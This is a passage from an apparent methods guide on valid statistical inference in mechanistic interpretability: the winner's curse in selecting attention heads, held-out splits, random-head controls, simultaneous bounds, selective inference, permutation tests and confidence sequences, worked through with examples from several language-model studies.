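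Naming a head only when it ranks first on both halves of the data can reintroduce the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher ranks 144 heads on each half, and none of them has an effect. The same head will come first on both halves 1 time in 144, and both of its estimates will then be inflated because it was selected on both halves. This hardly matters when effects are strong, but the researcher loses the exact guarantee that a single split would have given, with one half fixed for selection and the other for testing.

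One valid method of combining p-values from overlapping splits has each split select one head and test it, and assigns every other head a p-value of 1 for that split. The method accepts a head if at least half of its p-values are at or below α/2. If a head has no effect and a random split selects it with probability q, the expected share of its p-values at or below α/2 is at most qα/2, so the chance that this share reaches one half is at most qα. The values of q sum to one over all heads, so the chance of accepting any head with no effect is at most α. The drawbacks are a stricter threshold and the requirement that at least half of the splits select the head.

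Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used repeated splits on a task where a prompt redefines a familiar word, such as by saying that "small" means "big". The new meaning conflicts with the word's usual associations, such as "tiny". Wang patched in activations from a prompt without this conflict at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later question. Wang claimed that patching all three restored the right answer better than patching any two.

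Wang split the items into discovery and held-out sets 200 times for each model. In each split, Wang used only the discovery items to choose the layer, the site within it and the combination of positions to patch, then used the held-out items to measure the advantage of patching three positions over patching the best two. The table gives this advantage in units of normalised recovery. The column for all items uses the layer and site where the three-position patch did best on the full data.

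| Model | Items | Advantage on all items | Mean held-out advantage | 95% interval over splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 14 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.58 |
| OLMo-1B | 32 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

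The held-out advantage is close to the full-data figure in four models and about half of it in the model with only 14 items, which is roughly what the winner's curse predicts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the layer in each split was chosen using fewer items and could have been a different one. The advantage was positive in 83% to 100% of splits, but those percentages aren't p-values, because all 200 splits for a model reuse the same 32 items, or the same 14 in the model with fewer items.

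### A worked example in GPT-2 small

In the word-copying study, Huang split the 200 examples in half once, before measuring any head. Each example was a sequence in which four random words appear and the first three then repeat, so the right continuation is the fourth word. Huang scored the log-probability of the right word. Accuracy would have been a poor choice because GPT-2 small already got 99.5% of the sequences right, and a head can lower the right word's probability a good deal without changing the model's top prediction.

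When each of the 144 heads was zero-ablated in turn on the discovery half, four of the top five were in the first two layers and one was in the last. The rankings of all 144 heads on the discovery and held-out halves had a correlation of 0.974. The held-out effect of 0.412 nats per head (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474) means that ablating one of the five cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

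Huang compared this figure with those for 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and for 1,000 sets matched to the selected heads' layers, which averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets did as well as the selected one.

The heads might still matter for text in general rather than for copying in particular. To check, Huang also ablated them on simple addition problems and subtracted that effect from the effect on copying. Ablation did about two thirds as much damage on addition as on copying, a difference of 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that the p-value for the selected heads was 0.078. Before a larger run with 500 examples per task, Huang committed to running it once and reporting the result regardless. The selected heads again had a larger effect than both sets of controls, but the difference between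 tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

The held-out data support a real effect on copying but don't establish that it is specific to copying. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so addition is a rather odd comparison task, and Huang tried no other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the same procedure found a specific effect, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001.

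Huang also found a programming error that no split of the prompts would have caught. An attention layer computes an output for each head, joins the outputs and then mixes them with a final matrix, the output projection. The code Huang was auditing zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

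The faulty intervention is as repeatable as the correct one, so its top five could easily have passed a held-out test too. Passing would have shown only that zeroing those slices has an effect on new prompts. A direct check of the code catches the error, and Huang's pipeline includes a check that the intervention zeroes exactly the requested head's values before mixing and leaves the other heads' values unchanged.

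### What a random-head control tests

If k of B random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). This tests the null hypothesis that the selected heads are no better than a random draw from all the heads, rather than the hypothesis that their effect is zero or that it is limited to one task.

Beating randomly drawn heads is often an easy test to pass. A search picks heads because their effects are large, so if the ranking is at all stable, they will beat typical heads on new prompts. In Huang's study, the rank correlation of 0.974 made this result nearly certain before any random heads were drawn. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones makes the test stricter when some layers matter for every task, as early layers often do.

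The control needs many draws. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, drew five random sets of 29 heads, all matched to the selected heads by layer. Steering the model through them succeeded at rates ranging from 0.008 to 0.650, so the result of a comparison with only one set could have depended on which set was drawn. Bootstrapping the test items doesn't help because it measures variation between items, not between random sets. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so a researcher testing several sets of heads will need hundreds of draws.

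Some selected heads don't even outperform random heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tested 12 sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to a chosen region, no set influenced the answer reliably more than random heads from the same layers. But when they blocked the heads from attending to the image, two of the sets did more damage than any of 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The first result alone would have suggested that the search had found nothing special, so a comparison with random heads applies only to the intervention tested.

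*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies models that misread an image because it contains a misleading word. The researchers ablated selected heads to reduce these errors. On two of three test sets, ablating random heads from the same layers gave essentially the same accuracy. On the hardest set, ablating the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The paper doesn't claim that its selection is better in these models, which seems right because there was only one random draw per test set.

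A more demanding control uses heads matched to the selected ones on observed behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* selected heads that made partly trained models favour the wrong name on the IOI task. It compared them with 200 control sets from the same layers, matched on six properties such as attention to each name and the size of the head's output. In one model with 160 million parameters, replacing the selected heads' outputs improved the logit difference by 1.092, and no control set exceeded 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the improvement was 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best control set. A comparison with random heads would probably have made the second result look much stronger than it is.

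A fair comparison matches controls to the selected components without using the effects under test, because choosing controls for their small ablation effects would guarantee a difference. *ObserverBench* (2026) paired each of eight selected heads with a control head from the same layer, using attention patterns and output size but no ablation results. On 256 separate prompts, ablating the selected heads lowered the score much more than ablating the controls did.

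None of these controls addresses specificity, which requires other tasks. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scored each head by the damage that ablating it did to one kind of problem, minus the largest damage it did to any other kind. Five heads in the model Qwen2.5-7B came out well on problems about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them cost 1.875 nats on those problems and at most 0.486 on the others. (A researcher who ranks heads by such a difference also has to re-measure the difference on new prompts, since it has a winner's curse of its own.)

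Even that doesn't show what the heads contribute. Quirke moved the heads' activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem to see whether the model would start adding. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But activations from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338 nats, so the heads were carrying something broader than the instruction to add.

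### How held-out prompts stop being independent

Huang's two halves share one sentence pattern and one pool of words. As with the IOI templates, this is fine for a claim about that generator's sequences, but the halves aren't independent for a claim about copying in general. If a head happens to matter more for this pattern than for others, the pattern inflates its effect in both halves, and the held-out test reproduces the error. Splitting by template and by name, so that no test prompt shares either with a discovery prompt, fixes this.

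*Copying Before Suppression* uses separate prompts for choosing heads, computing replacement activations and testing, with no names or templates shared between them. This left only three or four templates for the test, and the width of the interval depends heavily on whether one resamples them. In the separately trained model, the heads' effect was 0.180. Resampling individual items gave an interval from 0.110 to 0.248, while resampling templates first and then items within them gave 0.004 to 0.362. On a stricter score, all four models' intervals excluded zero under the first method, but only two did under the second.

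The wider intervals are right for a claim that extends beyond those templates, but they are probably still too narrow. With three templates, the bootstrap understates the variance between templates by a third on average, and only adding more templates would fix this.

Duplicate prompts can also undermine the held-out test. A prompt that appears in both sets gives the same measurement in each, so its sampling error carries over from the search to the test. If a researcher shuffles a file of 100 distinct prompts, each listed ten times, and splits it in half, nearly every prompt will appear in both halves. The held-out estimates will then repeat almost all of the inflation in the discovery estimates, and a standard error calculated as if there were 500 separate test prompts will be less than half of what it should be. Repeats are harmless if they occur by chance in independent draws from a generator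 and the claim is only about that generator's prompts.

Rerunning a study on the same prompts is not a replication, because it provides no evidence about new prompts. Huang reran each configuration and got result files that matched byte for byte, apart from the time stamp. This is good evidence that the code still produces the same results.

Held-out prompts become discovery prompts if a researcher tests a set of heads on them, finds the result disappointing, adjusts the search and tests again on the same prompts. With 20 independent attempts and no real effect, the chance of at least one p < 0.05 is 64%. The usual solution is to use a third set of prompts for intermediate decisions. *ObserverBench*, for example, ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts, and fixed the final eight before running the 256 confirmation prompts. For each way of arranging the evidence,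 *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also chose heads on 96 prompts and evaluated them on a separate 192.

Leakage is harder to see when the component comes from training. If a researcher fits a direction in activation space to maximise the patching effect on all the prompts and splits them afterwards, the test prompts have already shaped the component. In GPT-2 small, such a direction has 768 adjustable numbers, enough to fit the peculiarities of a few hundred prompts. A sparse autoencoder carries less risk because it is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to affect the behaviour under study. For both, the safe procedure is to finish training, freeze the component, and then generate the test prompts.

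### Preregistration and tests on new models

A split protects against choosing the component on the test data, but a researcher can still compute the held-out effect with four scores and report the best one. Preregistration guards against this by having the researcher write down the component, intervention, score, exclusions and threshold before running the test. It matters for null results too. In some of the later experiments, Quirke counted a failure to transfer as evidence only if the test had first passed registered checks that it was working. One test on a Llama model failed its checks, so it counted neither for nor against the claim.

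In medicine, preregistration is credible partly because a trial takes years. Huang's 500-example run took about seven minutes on one processor, so anyone could do such a run first and register the plan afterwards. Preregistration would be more credible here if someone else chose the random seed for the test prompts after the plan was public.

Bugaud proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. According to the abstract, the procedure splits whole networks rather than prompts. In the first stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating any test data, and tests it blind on networks that were not used to form it. In the second, the researcher intervenes on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls. In the third, the researcher checks whether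 the claim still holds in a different setting without changing any adjustable parameters.

Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks. A registered rule predicted which of 300 newly trained networks had the property in question. Of the networks it flagged, 97.8% had the property, and it flagged 92.0% of all the networks that had it. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. That rejection rate is perhaps the most useful number in the abstract, because someone presumably found those 13 plausible enough to propose.

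A claim about networks in general needs tests on other models, but a head's index in one model doesn't identify the corresponding head in another. Huang's procedure picked different heads in DistilGPT2, so its success there supports the procedure rather than the role of any particular head. For new models, researchers should therefore register a rule for finding the component and a prediction about what it will do.

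Few groups can train 300 language models. *Copying Before Suppression* used nine additional training runs of the 160-million-parameter model, released by other researchers, that differed in seed, data order or starting weights. All nine passed through the same early phase, in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. If the nine count as independent samples of such runs, the true share of runs with this phase could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence.

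## Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Sometimes a researcher has no prompts to spare for a held-out test, because the collection is small and hand-written or because only a table of measured effects remains. She can still make valid claims about the component that ranked first by using confidence intervals wide enough to cover every candidate's effect at once, working out the distribution of the component's estimate given that it ranked first, or rerunning the whole search on shuffled data.

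### Bounds that hold for every component at once

Suppose a researcher has 144 intervals, one for each head, and there is at least a 95% probability that all 144 contain their true effects. She can look at all the results, pick any head for any reason, and report its interval. That interval is wrong only if at least one of the 144 is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this simultaneous inference.

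For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides such intervals. Its starting point is that any such score D with mean θ satisfies E[exp(t(D − θ))] ≤ exp(t²/8) for every t. With n independent prompts, the corresponding bound for the sum of the deviations is exp(nt²/8). If the sample mean exceeds θ by u or more, that sum is at least nu, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most exp(nt²/8 − tnu) for any positive t. The choice t = 4u makes the bound as small as possible, namely exp(−2nu²). Underestimates obey the same bound, so

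P(|D̄ − θ| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−2nu²).

The union bound extends this to N components. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any component's estimate is off by u or more is at most 2N exp(−2nu²). Setting this equal to the permitted error rate δ gives the number of prompts:

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2u²).

A 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 prompts for one component, 1,732 for all 144 heads, and 2,813 for 32,000 sparse autoencoder features. The number of prompts required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

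The argument holds for any dependence between heads, but the prompts must be independent and the list of candidates must include everything the researcher searched. In the earlier example with 12 token positions and three output scores, N is 5,184 and the number of prompts required rises to 2,449. Counting candidates this way doesn't work for fitted directions, because N is infinite.

With enough prompts for a normal approximation, the usual tool is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of N intervals an error rate of δ/N. For 144 heads, this replaces the factor 1.96 with 3.58 and makes every interval 1.8 times as wide. Choosing one head on half the prompts and testing it on the other half makes its interval only 1.41 times as wide. Even after correcting for the number of heads tested, splitting gives narrower intervals for up to four chosen heads. For five or more, Bonferroni over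 all 144 heads on the full sample gives narrower ones. With eight or fewer candidates, Bonferroni on the full sample gives a narrower interval than an even split even when only one head is chosen.

The Bonferroni correction does not use the correlation between the heads' estimates. A researcher can account for it by bootstrapping whole prompts, keeping every head's result on a prompt together. For each resample, she records the largest standardised error across heads, and she then uses the 95th percentile of these maxima in place of 3.58. This often reduces the factor only modestly. If every pair of the 144 estimates has a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 3.4.

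### When the search finds the right heads

With a bound on every error, we can also tell when the ranking is trustworthy. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen prove a result of this kind for the first stage of their search. They prompted Pythia-410M with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They study the count effect, which is how much the logit difference between the two words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

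Their search starts with an attribution score, which measures how strongly a head's output points towards one answer word over the other. This is cheap because it requires no intervention. Let sᵢ be the true change in head i's score between the two counts, and ŝᵢ its average over n independent pairs of prompts. The theorem assumes that each pair's deviation Z from the true change satisfies E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t²ν²/2) for every t, as it would for a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation ν. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N heads satisfies

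|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ η, where η = ν √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n).

If the change in score stays within an interval of length 1, ν is at most 1/2 and the formula reduces to the Hoeffding bound. When heads are ranked by the absolute size of their true changes, a gap of more than 2η between ranks m and m + 1 guarantees that the top m heads in the sample are exactly the true top m. Sampling error can lower a head above the gap by at most η and raise a head below it by at most η, so every head above the gap still ranks ahead of every head below it.

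The gap condition is hard to meet. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and the search used 48 pairs, so at 95% confidence η is 0.63ν and the gap must exceed 1.27ν. Recovering a list with a boundary gap of 0.1ν would take about 7,700 pairs. The shortlist included half of the heads, and heads near the middle of a ranking tend to have similar scores, so exact recovery is unlikely. A shortlist doesn't really need exact recovery, though, because the same bound guarantees that it will include any head whose true score exceeds the true score at rank m + 1 by more than 2η.

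The theorem doesn't cover the later stages of the search, which use interventions. Attribution is only a proxy for a causal effect. The summed attribution scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, across 500 randomly chosen sets of heads in each of four symbol orderings. In three of the orderings, only one prompt is possible for each count, so 48 copies of a pair amount to a sample of one.

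### Conditioning on the win

Simultaneous intervals provide unconditional coverage, so their coverage can still be poor when a head is selected by luck. Neufeld and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction in the simulation described earlier, where only one candidate had a real effect. The nominal 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true effect in 98.3% of data sets overall, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate ranked first.

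Conditional selective inference corrects for this by replacing the ordinary distribution of the winner's estimate with its distribution given that it won. Suppose that the estimates are independent and normal with standard error 1, and that the winner has true effect θ. Its estimate must be larger than the runner-up's, but the runner-up's estimate is random too and depends on other unknown effects. Neufeld and colleagues therefore condition on the runner-up's observed value l as well. The result is a normal distribution with everything below l cut off, and θ is the only unknown:

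P(X ≥ x | X > l) = (1 − Φ(x − θ)) / (1 − Φ(l − θ)).

Setting θ = 0 gives a one-sided p-value. The 95% interval contains every θ for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975. For a winner at x = 3.0, the results are:

| Method | Runner-up | One-sided p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not used | 0.001 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Bonferroni over 144 | not used | 0.19 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Conditional | 1.0 | 0.009 | 0.6 to 5.0 |
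| Conditional | 2.9 | 0.72 | −33.9 to 4.0 |

A score of 3.0 is unremarkable if the runner-up is at 2.9, because any winner had to score at least 2.9. If the runner-up is at 1.0, the winner is far above its cut-off and the correction is small, but a runner-up that low is realistic only with few candidates. If the other 143 heads have no effect and independent errors, the largest of their scores will typically be around 2.6, which gives a conditional p-value of 0.29. Bonferroni gives a smaller p-value in that case.

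The interval in the last row is so wide because very negative values of θ are hard to rule out. If θ were −30, an estimate above 2.9 would be extremely rare, but any that occurred would probably be only just above 2.9, as the researcher's was. When the gap g between the top two estimates is small, the lower end of the interval lies about 3.7/g standard errors below the winner's estimate. Near-ties are common enough that the average of 1/g is infinite. This is consistent with a 2021 proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb, cited by Neufeld and colleagues, that intervals of this kind have infinite expected width. With 144 independent heads and no real effects, the gap averages about a third of a standard error, so the interval will often extend more than ten standard errors below the winner's estimate.

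Near-ties are a problem for strong effects too. If the top two heads are at 10.0 and 9.9, the winner's conditional p-value is 0.37, although nobody would doubt that it has an effect. This could easily happen in a circuit where several heads have the same function. The remedy is to condition on a less specific event. If the researcher decided in advance to report the top two heads, each of them only had to exceed the third. With the third at 1.0, both p-values are practically zero. But she can't choose the length of the list after seeing where the big gap is, because the gap then becomes part of the selection.

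The same calculation works for heads measured on the same prompts, with a different cut-off. Let c be the covariance between the winner's estimate X and a rival's estimate Y, divided by the variance of X. For normal estimates, Y − cX is independent of X. If c is below 1, X is at least Y exactly when X is at least (Y − cX)/(1 − c). The largest of these values across all rivals replaces l as the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and equal standard errors, a runner-up at 2.9 gives a cut-off of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.53 instead of 0.72.

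A head beats all the others when the estimates satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which define a region called a polyhedron. Ranking by absolute size gives a union of two polyhedra, since the winner's estimate can be positive or negative. Sarfati and Vilfort derive intervals for any such union. They also show that the intervals remain valid in large samples when the estimates are only approximately normal and the researcher has to estimate their covariances.

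### Added noise, thinning and carving

Very wide intervals arise when a head's score was barely high enough for it to be selected, because the search then used nearly all the information about that head. Researchers can leave more information for the test by adding random noise to the scores, ranking the noisy scores, and then analysing the original scores conditional on the noisy ranking.

Suppose again that the winner's original estimate is 3.0, and that the runner-up's noisy estimate is 2.9. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one standard error, the p-value for no effect is 0.04, compared with 0.72 when no noise is added and the runner-up is at 2.9. With noise, the head could have won with an original estimate of 2.5 if the noise raised it enough, or lost with 3.5 if the noise lowered it enough, so winning restricts its original estimate much less. The noise also makes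 the ranking less accurate, so the researcher will more often test the wrong head.

Data thinning uses noise to divide one estimate into two independent ones. Suppose Y is normal with mean θ and known standard deviation σ. Choose a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draw noise ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and set

Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = Y − Y₁.

Y₁ and Y₂ have zero covariance, because Y contributes ε(1 − ε)σ² and the noise contributes −ε(1 − ε)σ². Since they are jointly normal, they are also independent. The researcher picks a head using Y₁ and estimates its effect by Y₂/(1 − ε). This estimate has standard error σ/√(1 − ε), the same as if the researcher had used a fraction ε of the prompts to pick the head and the rest to estimate its effect.

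Thinning needs only an estimate and a standard error for each head, so it works for some published tables where splitting is impossible. If the heads share prompts, the researcher also needs the covariances between their estimates, because the added noise must have the same correlations as the estimates. With independent noise, one head's Y₁ would still be correlated with another head's Y₂, and some of the selection bias would remain. Few papers publish those covariances. A researcher who has the results for each prompt can estimate them, but she can also split the prompts instead.

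Data carving chooses a head on the discovery prompts, as splitting does, but then tests it on all the prompts, conditional on that choice. If the chosen head barely beat the others, its discovery results add very little, and the interval is about as wide as one from the held-out prompts alone. If it won easily, the interval is close to an ordinary one from the full sample. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting. However, carving requires the distribution of a sum of truncated and untruncated parts, and software for it is not generally available.

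### Does greedy search have a tractable selection event?

All these conditional methods except thinning depend on the selection rule. A greedy search at least follows a written rule, but Neufeld and colleagues note that statisticians usually have to work out the selection event again for each new rule.

In the last stage of their search, Li and colleagues start with an empty set and 48 candidate heads, and repeatedly add the head that most improves the set's score, up to 12 heads. A full run evaluates 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 sets and makes 498 comparisons between each step's winner and its rivals. If the score were a simple average over prompts, each comparison would be a linear inequality between averages, so the set of averages that produce a given search path would be a polyhedron.

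Half of their actual score measures how much of the count effect disappears when the heads are ablated, and the other half measures how closely patching reproduces the effect in both directions. The score contains absolute values and divides by the count effect. The division cancels when comparing two sets on the same data, and each absolute value becomes linear once the sign of the expression inside it is known. The selection event is therefore a union of polyhedra if the replacement activations are fixed in advance. Listing every polyhedron would be impractical, but Sarfati and Vilfort show that inference remains valid, though less precise, when the researcher can describe only the part of the event around the observed data. Here that part would be the observed path with the observed signs.

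The selection event is tractable in theory, but the test would probably have little power. It conditions on hundreds of comparisons, and a near-tie in any one can remove most of the information. Near-ties seem likely in this search, because three runs with different random prompts selected sets of eight, seven and six heads, and the two least similar sets shared only five of the nine heads they contained between them. The normal approximation is also doubtful with 48 pairs of prompts and more than ten times as many comparisons.

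The union bound may be more practical, because it can cover every set that the search could have reached. If each set's score is an average over prompts and lies between 0 and 1, about 11,000 prompts are enough to estimate the score of every set of up to 12 of the 384 heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Covering all 2¹⁴⁴ sets of heads in GPT-2 small takes about 20,700 prompts. The researcher only has to evaluate the sets that the search visits, and she can change the search rule halfway through. Testing a single set on that many held-out prompts would give a much narrower interval, so the bound is useful mainly when the search keeps changing.

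### Repeating the search on permuted data

A permutation test requires only a computer program that carries out the selection, not a description of the selection event. Under the null hypothesis, the data are exchangeable, meaning that certain rearrangements leave their joint distribution unchanged. The real data set is then a typical member of the collection of rearranged data sets, and any result computed from it is typical of the results computed in the same way from the others, however complicated the search.

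The researcher runs the full search on the real data and records a statistic T, such as the effect of the winning head. She then rearranges the data, reruns the full search and records the new winner's statistic. She computes the p-value from the number of rearrangements whose statistic is at least T, using the same formula as for random sets of heads. Rerunning the search is essential because if she only recomputed the original winner's effect, she would be comparing an effect selected for its size on the real data with effects that had not been selected on the rearranged data.

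For a ranking of single heads, this takes almost no extra computation. The saved results form a table of differences Dᵢ, with a row for each prompt and a column for each head. The null hypothesis is that each row is as likely to occur with all its signs reversed. To simulate it, the researcher can repeatedly flip the signs of whole rows at random and record the largest standardised mean each time. Flipping whole rows preserves the correlations between heads. Comparing every head, not just the top one, with the distribution of these maxima controls the chance of any false positive. Symmetry is a stronger assumption than an average effect of zero, but with standardised means and several hundred prompts the difference usually matters little.

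Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their full search. Each pair of prompts has a version with 150 Bs and a version with 50, and the null hypothesis is that swapping these labels within a pair doesn't change the joint distribution. In each of 99 trials, they swapped the labels in randomly chosen pairs and repeated the attribution ranking, the screening, the greedy search and the calculation of replacement activations. The test statistic was a version of the search's score, in logits and without the division, computed on separate evaluation prompts. It was 2.69 on the real data (95% interval 2.55 to 2.80), and no trial reached that value, so p = 0.01, the smallest p-value that 99 trials can give. At 95% confidence, the true probability of reaching 2.69 under the null hypothesis could be as high as 3.7%.

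The researchers could run this test only for randomly ordered symbols. Each of the other three orderings has only one possible pair, so swapping labels provides no information about other prompts.

The result is convincing evidence that the search didn't create the effect out of noise, but weak evidence that these heads are special. The statistic can't exceed the count effect in the data being analysed, and random label swaps nearly eliminate that effect. In the study's main runs, the count effect was 3.18 logits for random orderings. After random swaps across 96 evaluation pairs, its standard deviation would be roughly 0.33. A set of heads responsible for only half of the effect would therefore almost certainly have passed the test too.

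The comparison with random heads is more informative about that. In the main runs, ablating the selected heads removed 87% of the count effect, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 7%. The researchers also used symbol prompts with yes/no answers to select eight heads, then ablated them on a task that involved judging which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated matched random heads.

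Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a maximum statistic for a search over about 32,000 features. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, tends to answer open-ended personal questions in the vocabulary of philosophy of mind. The researchers compared 1,633 of these answers with 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as a soup recipe, and found the feature with the largest difference in mean activation, 31.55. They then randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups 200 times and found the largest difference across all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55 (p < 0.005).

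This shuffle treats individual answers as exchangeable, but there were only 40 prompts with 100 answers each, and the paper notes that answers to the same prompt aren't independent. A feature that responds to soup will be active in most of the 100 soup answers, and shuffling single answers spreads these evenly between the groups. This makes the null distribution too narrow. Shuffling whole prompts would be better, though the conclusion would probably still hold. If a feature averages 31.55 on all 20 personal prompts and zero on the others, randomly regrouping the prompts gives differences with a standard deviation of about 5, far smaller than the original difference of 31.55.

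The statistic also has to match the claim. The value 31.55 belongs to a feature that ranked 15th by the study's main criterion. The top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87, still far above the range of the shuffled maxima. Both numbers are differences in activation, so this test supports an association with the vocabulary. Evidence for a causal effect has to come from the study's steering experiments.

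*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) permuted scores across heads instead of rearranging prompts. It scored 192 heads of Gemma 4 31B on how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences. It also measured how much ablating each head hurt performance on four tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four heads that ranked first or second for damage on some task were also among the top 38 for word matching. If word-matching scores were assigned to heads at random, all four would be in the top 38 with probability 0.0013.

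Bektursun then allowed for choices that an analyst could have made differently. Each of 10,000 shuffles could use the most favourable of three cut-offs, which raised the p-value to 0.0037. When it could also use the most favourable of three kinds of attention score, the p-value rose to 0.0133, ten times the original figure. (Oddly, allowing for the three scores alone left it at 0.0013, whereas three unrelated scores would roughly triple it.)

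Keeping the four heads fixed is legitimate here because they were selected using ablation results, and the test shuffles only the word-matching scores. But the test assumes that those scores are exchangeable across all 192 heads, and three of the four heads are in the same layer. If that layer contains many word-matching heads and many heads that matter for the tasks, a difference between layers will show up as a link between the two properties in individual heads. Shuffling scores only within each layer would avoid this.

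Five heads, not just these four, ranked first or second for damage on at least one task, and the fifth ranked only 114th for word matching. Bektursun reports that four successes out of five give p = 0.006 at the original cut-off. At the loosest of the three cut-offs, p is 0.017, and correcting for the three attention scores could raise it to about 0.05.

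## Stopping early and adapting an evaluation as it runs

Naming one head in advance removes the winner's curse across heads, but a researcher can still mislead herself by choosing when to stop. Suppose the head has no effect, and she tests it after every 100 prompts, planning to stop as soon as p < 0.05. The first test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and every later test raises the overall chance of getting one.

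Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of getting at least one significant result from repeated tests when two treatments are equally good. With equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance is 14% for five tests, 19% for ten, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. It approaches 100% as testing continues, because the largest deviations of a running mean after n observations grow, very slowly, like √(2 ln ln n) standard errors and eventually pass 1.96 or any other fixed cut-off. The calculation assumes normal outcomes with a known variance, so it also applies to a head's average effect over batches of prompts.

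Stopping early also inflates the estimate. If a study ends at its first inspection because the effect exceeded a cut-off, its estimate has the same upward bias as the estimate for a head selected by a threshold.

Researchers in other fields commonly check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this. It's even easier in interpretability, where running another batch of prompts may take seconds.

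Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. Ten tests at p < 0.0106 have a combined error rate of 5%. But the researcher has to fix the number of tests in advance, and many evaluations have no such plan.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) for evaluations that researchers monitor while running them. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. In a patching study, the inputs are pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and the intervention distribution contains only one intervention if the researcher always patches the same heads. In a test of whether a pruned network still computes like the original, each intervention might swap the activations of randomly chosen hidden units between two inputs.

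She then defines a score Y between 0 and 1. Y could be clipped recovery, or it could be 1 when the two networks disagree and 0 when they agree. The estimand θ is the average of Y over both distributions, and she estimates it with the mean of Y on random draws.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid at one sample size, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

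P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

If every interval in the series contains θ, so does the one at which she stops, whatever her reason for stopping.

The simplest version of CIF divides the permitted error rate δ among all sample sizes, giving sample size n the share

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. By the union bound, the chance that any interval in the series misses is then at most δ. Using δₙ in place of δ in the Hoeffding interval gives a half-width of

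bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.095, which is 2.2 times the fixed-sample Hoeffding interval's 0.043. Narrowing it to 0.043 would take about 5,800 samples.

Much of this extra width allows for inspections that nobody makes. If the researcher looks only after every 100 samples, she can allot an error probability of 6δ/(π²k²) to the kth inspection, and her tenth interval, at n = 1,000, has a half-width of 0.066. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) achieves almost the same width without restricting when she looks. For scores between 0 and 1, one of its formulas gives a half-width of 0.065 at n = 1,000. Another of its constructions stays at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval as the sample grows by five orders of magnitude.

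### Betting against a candidate mean

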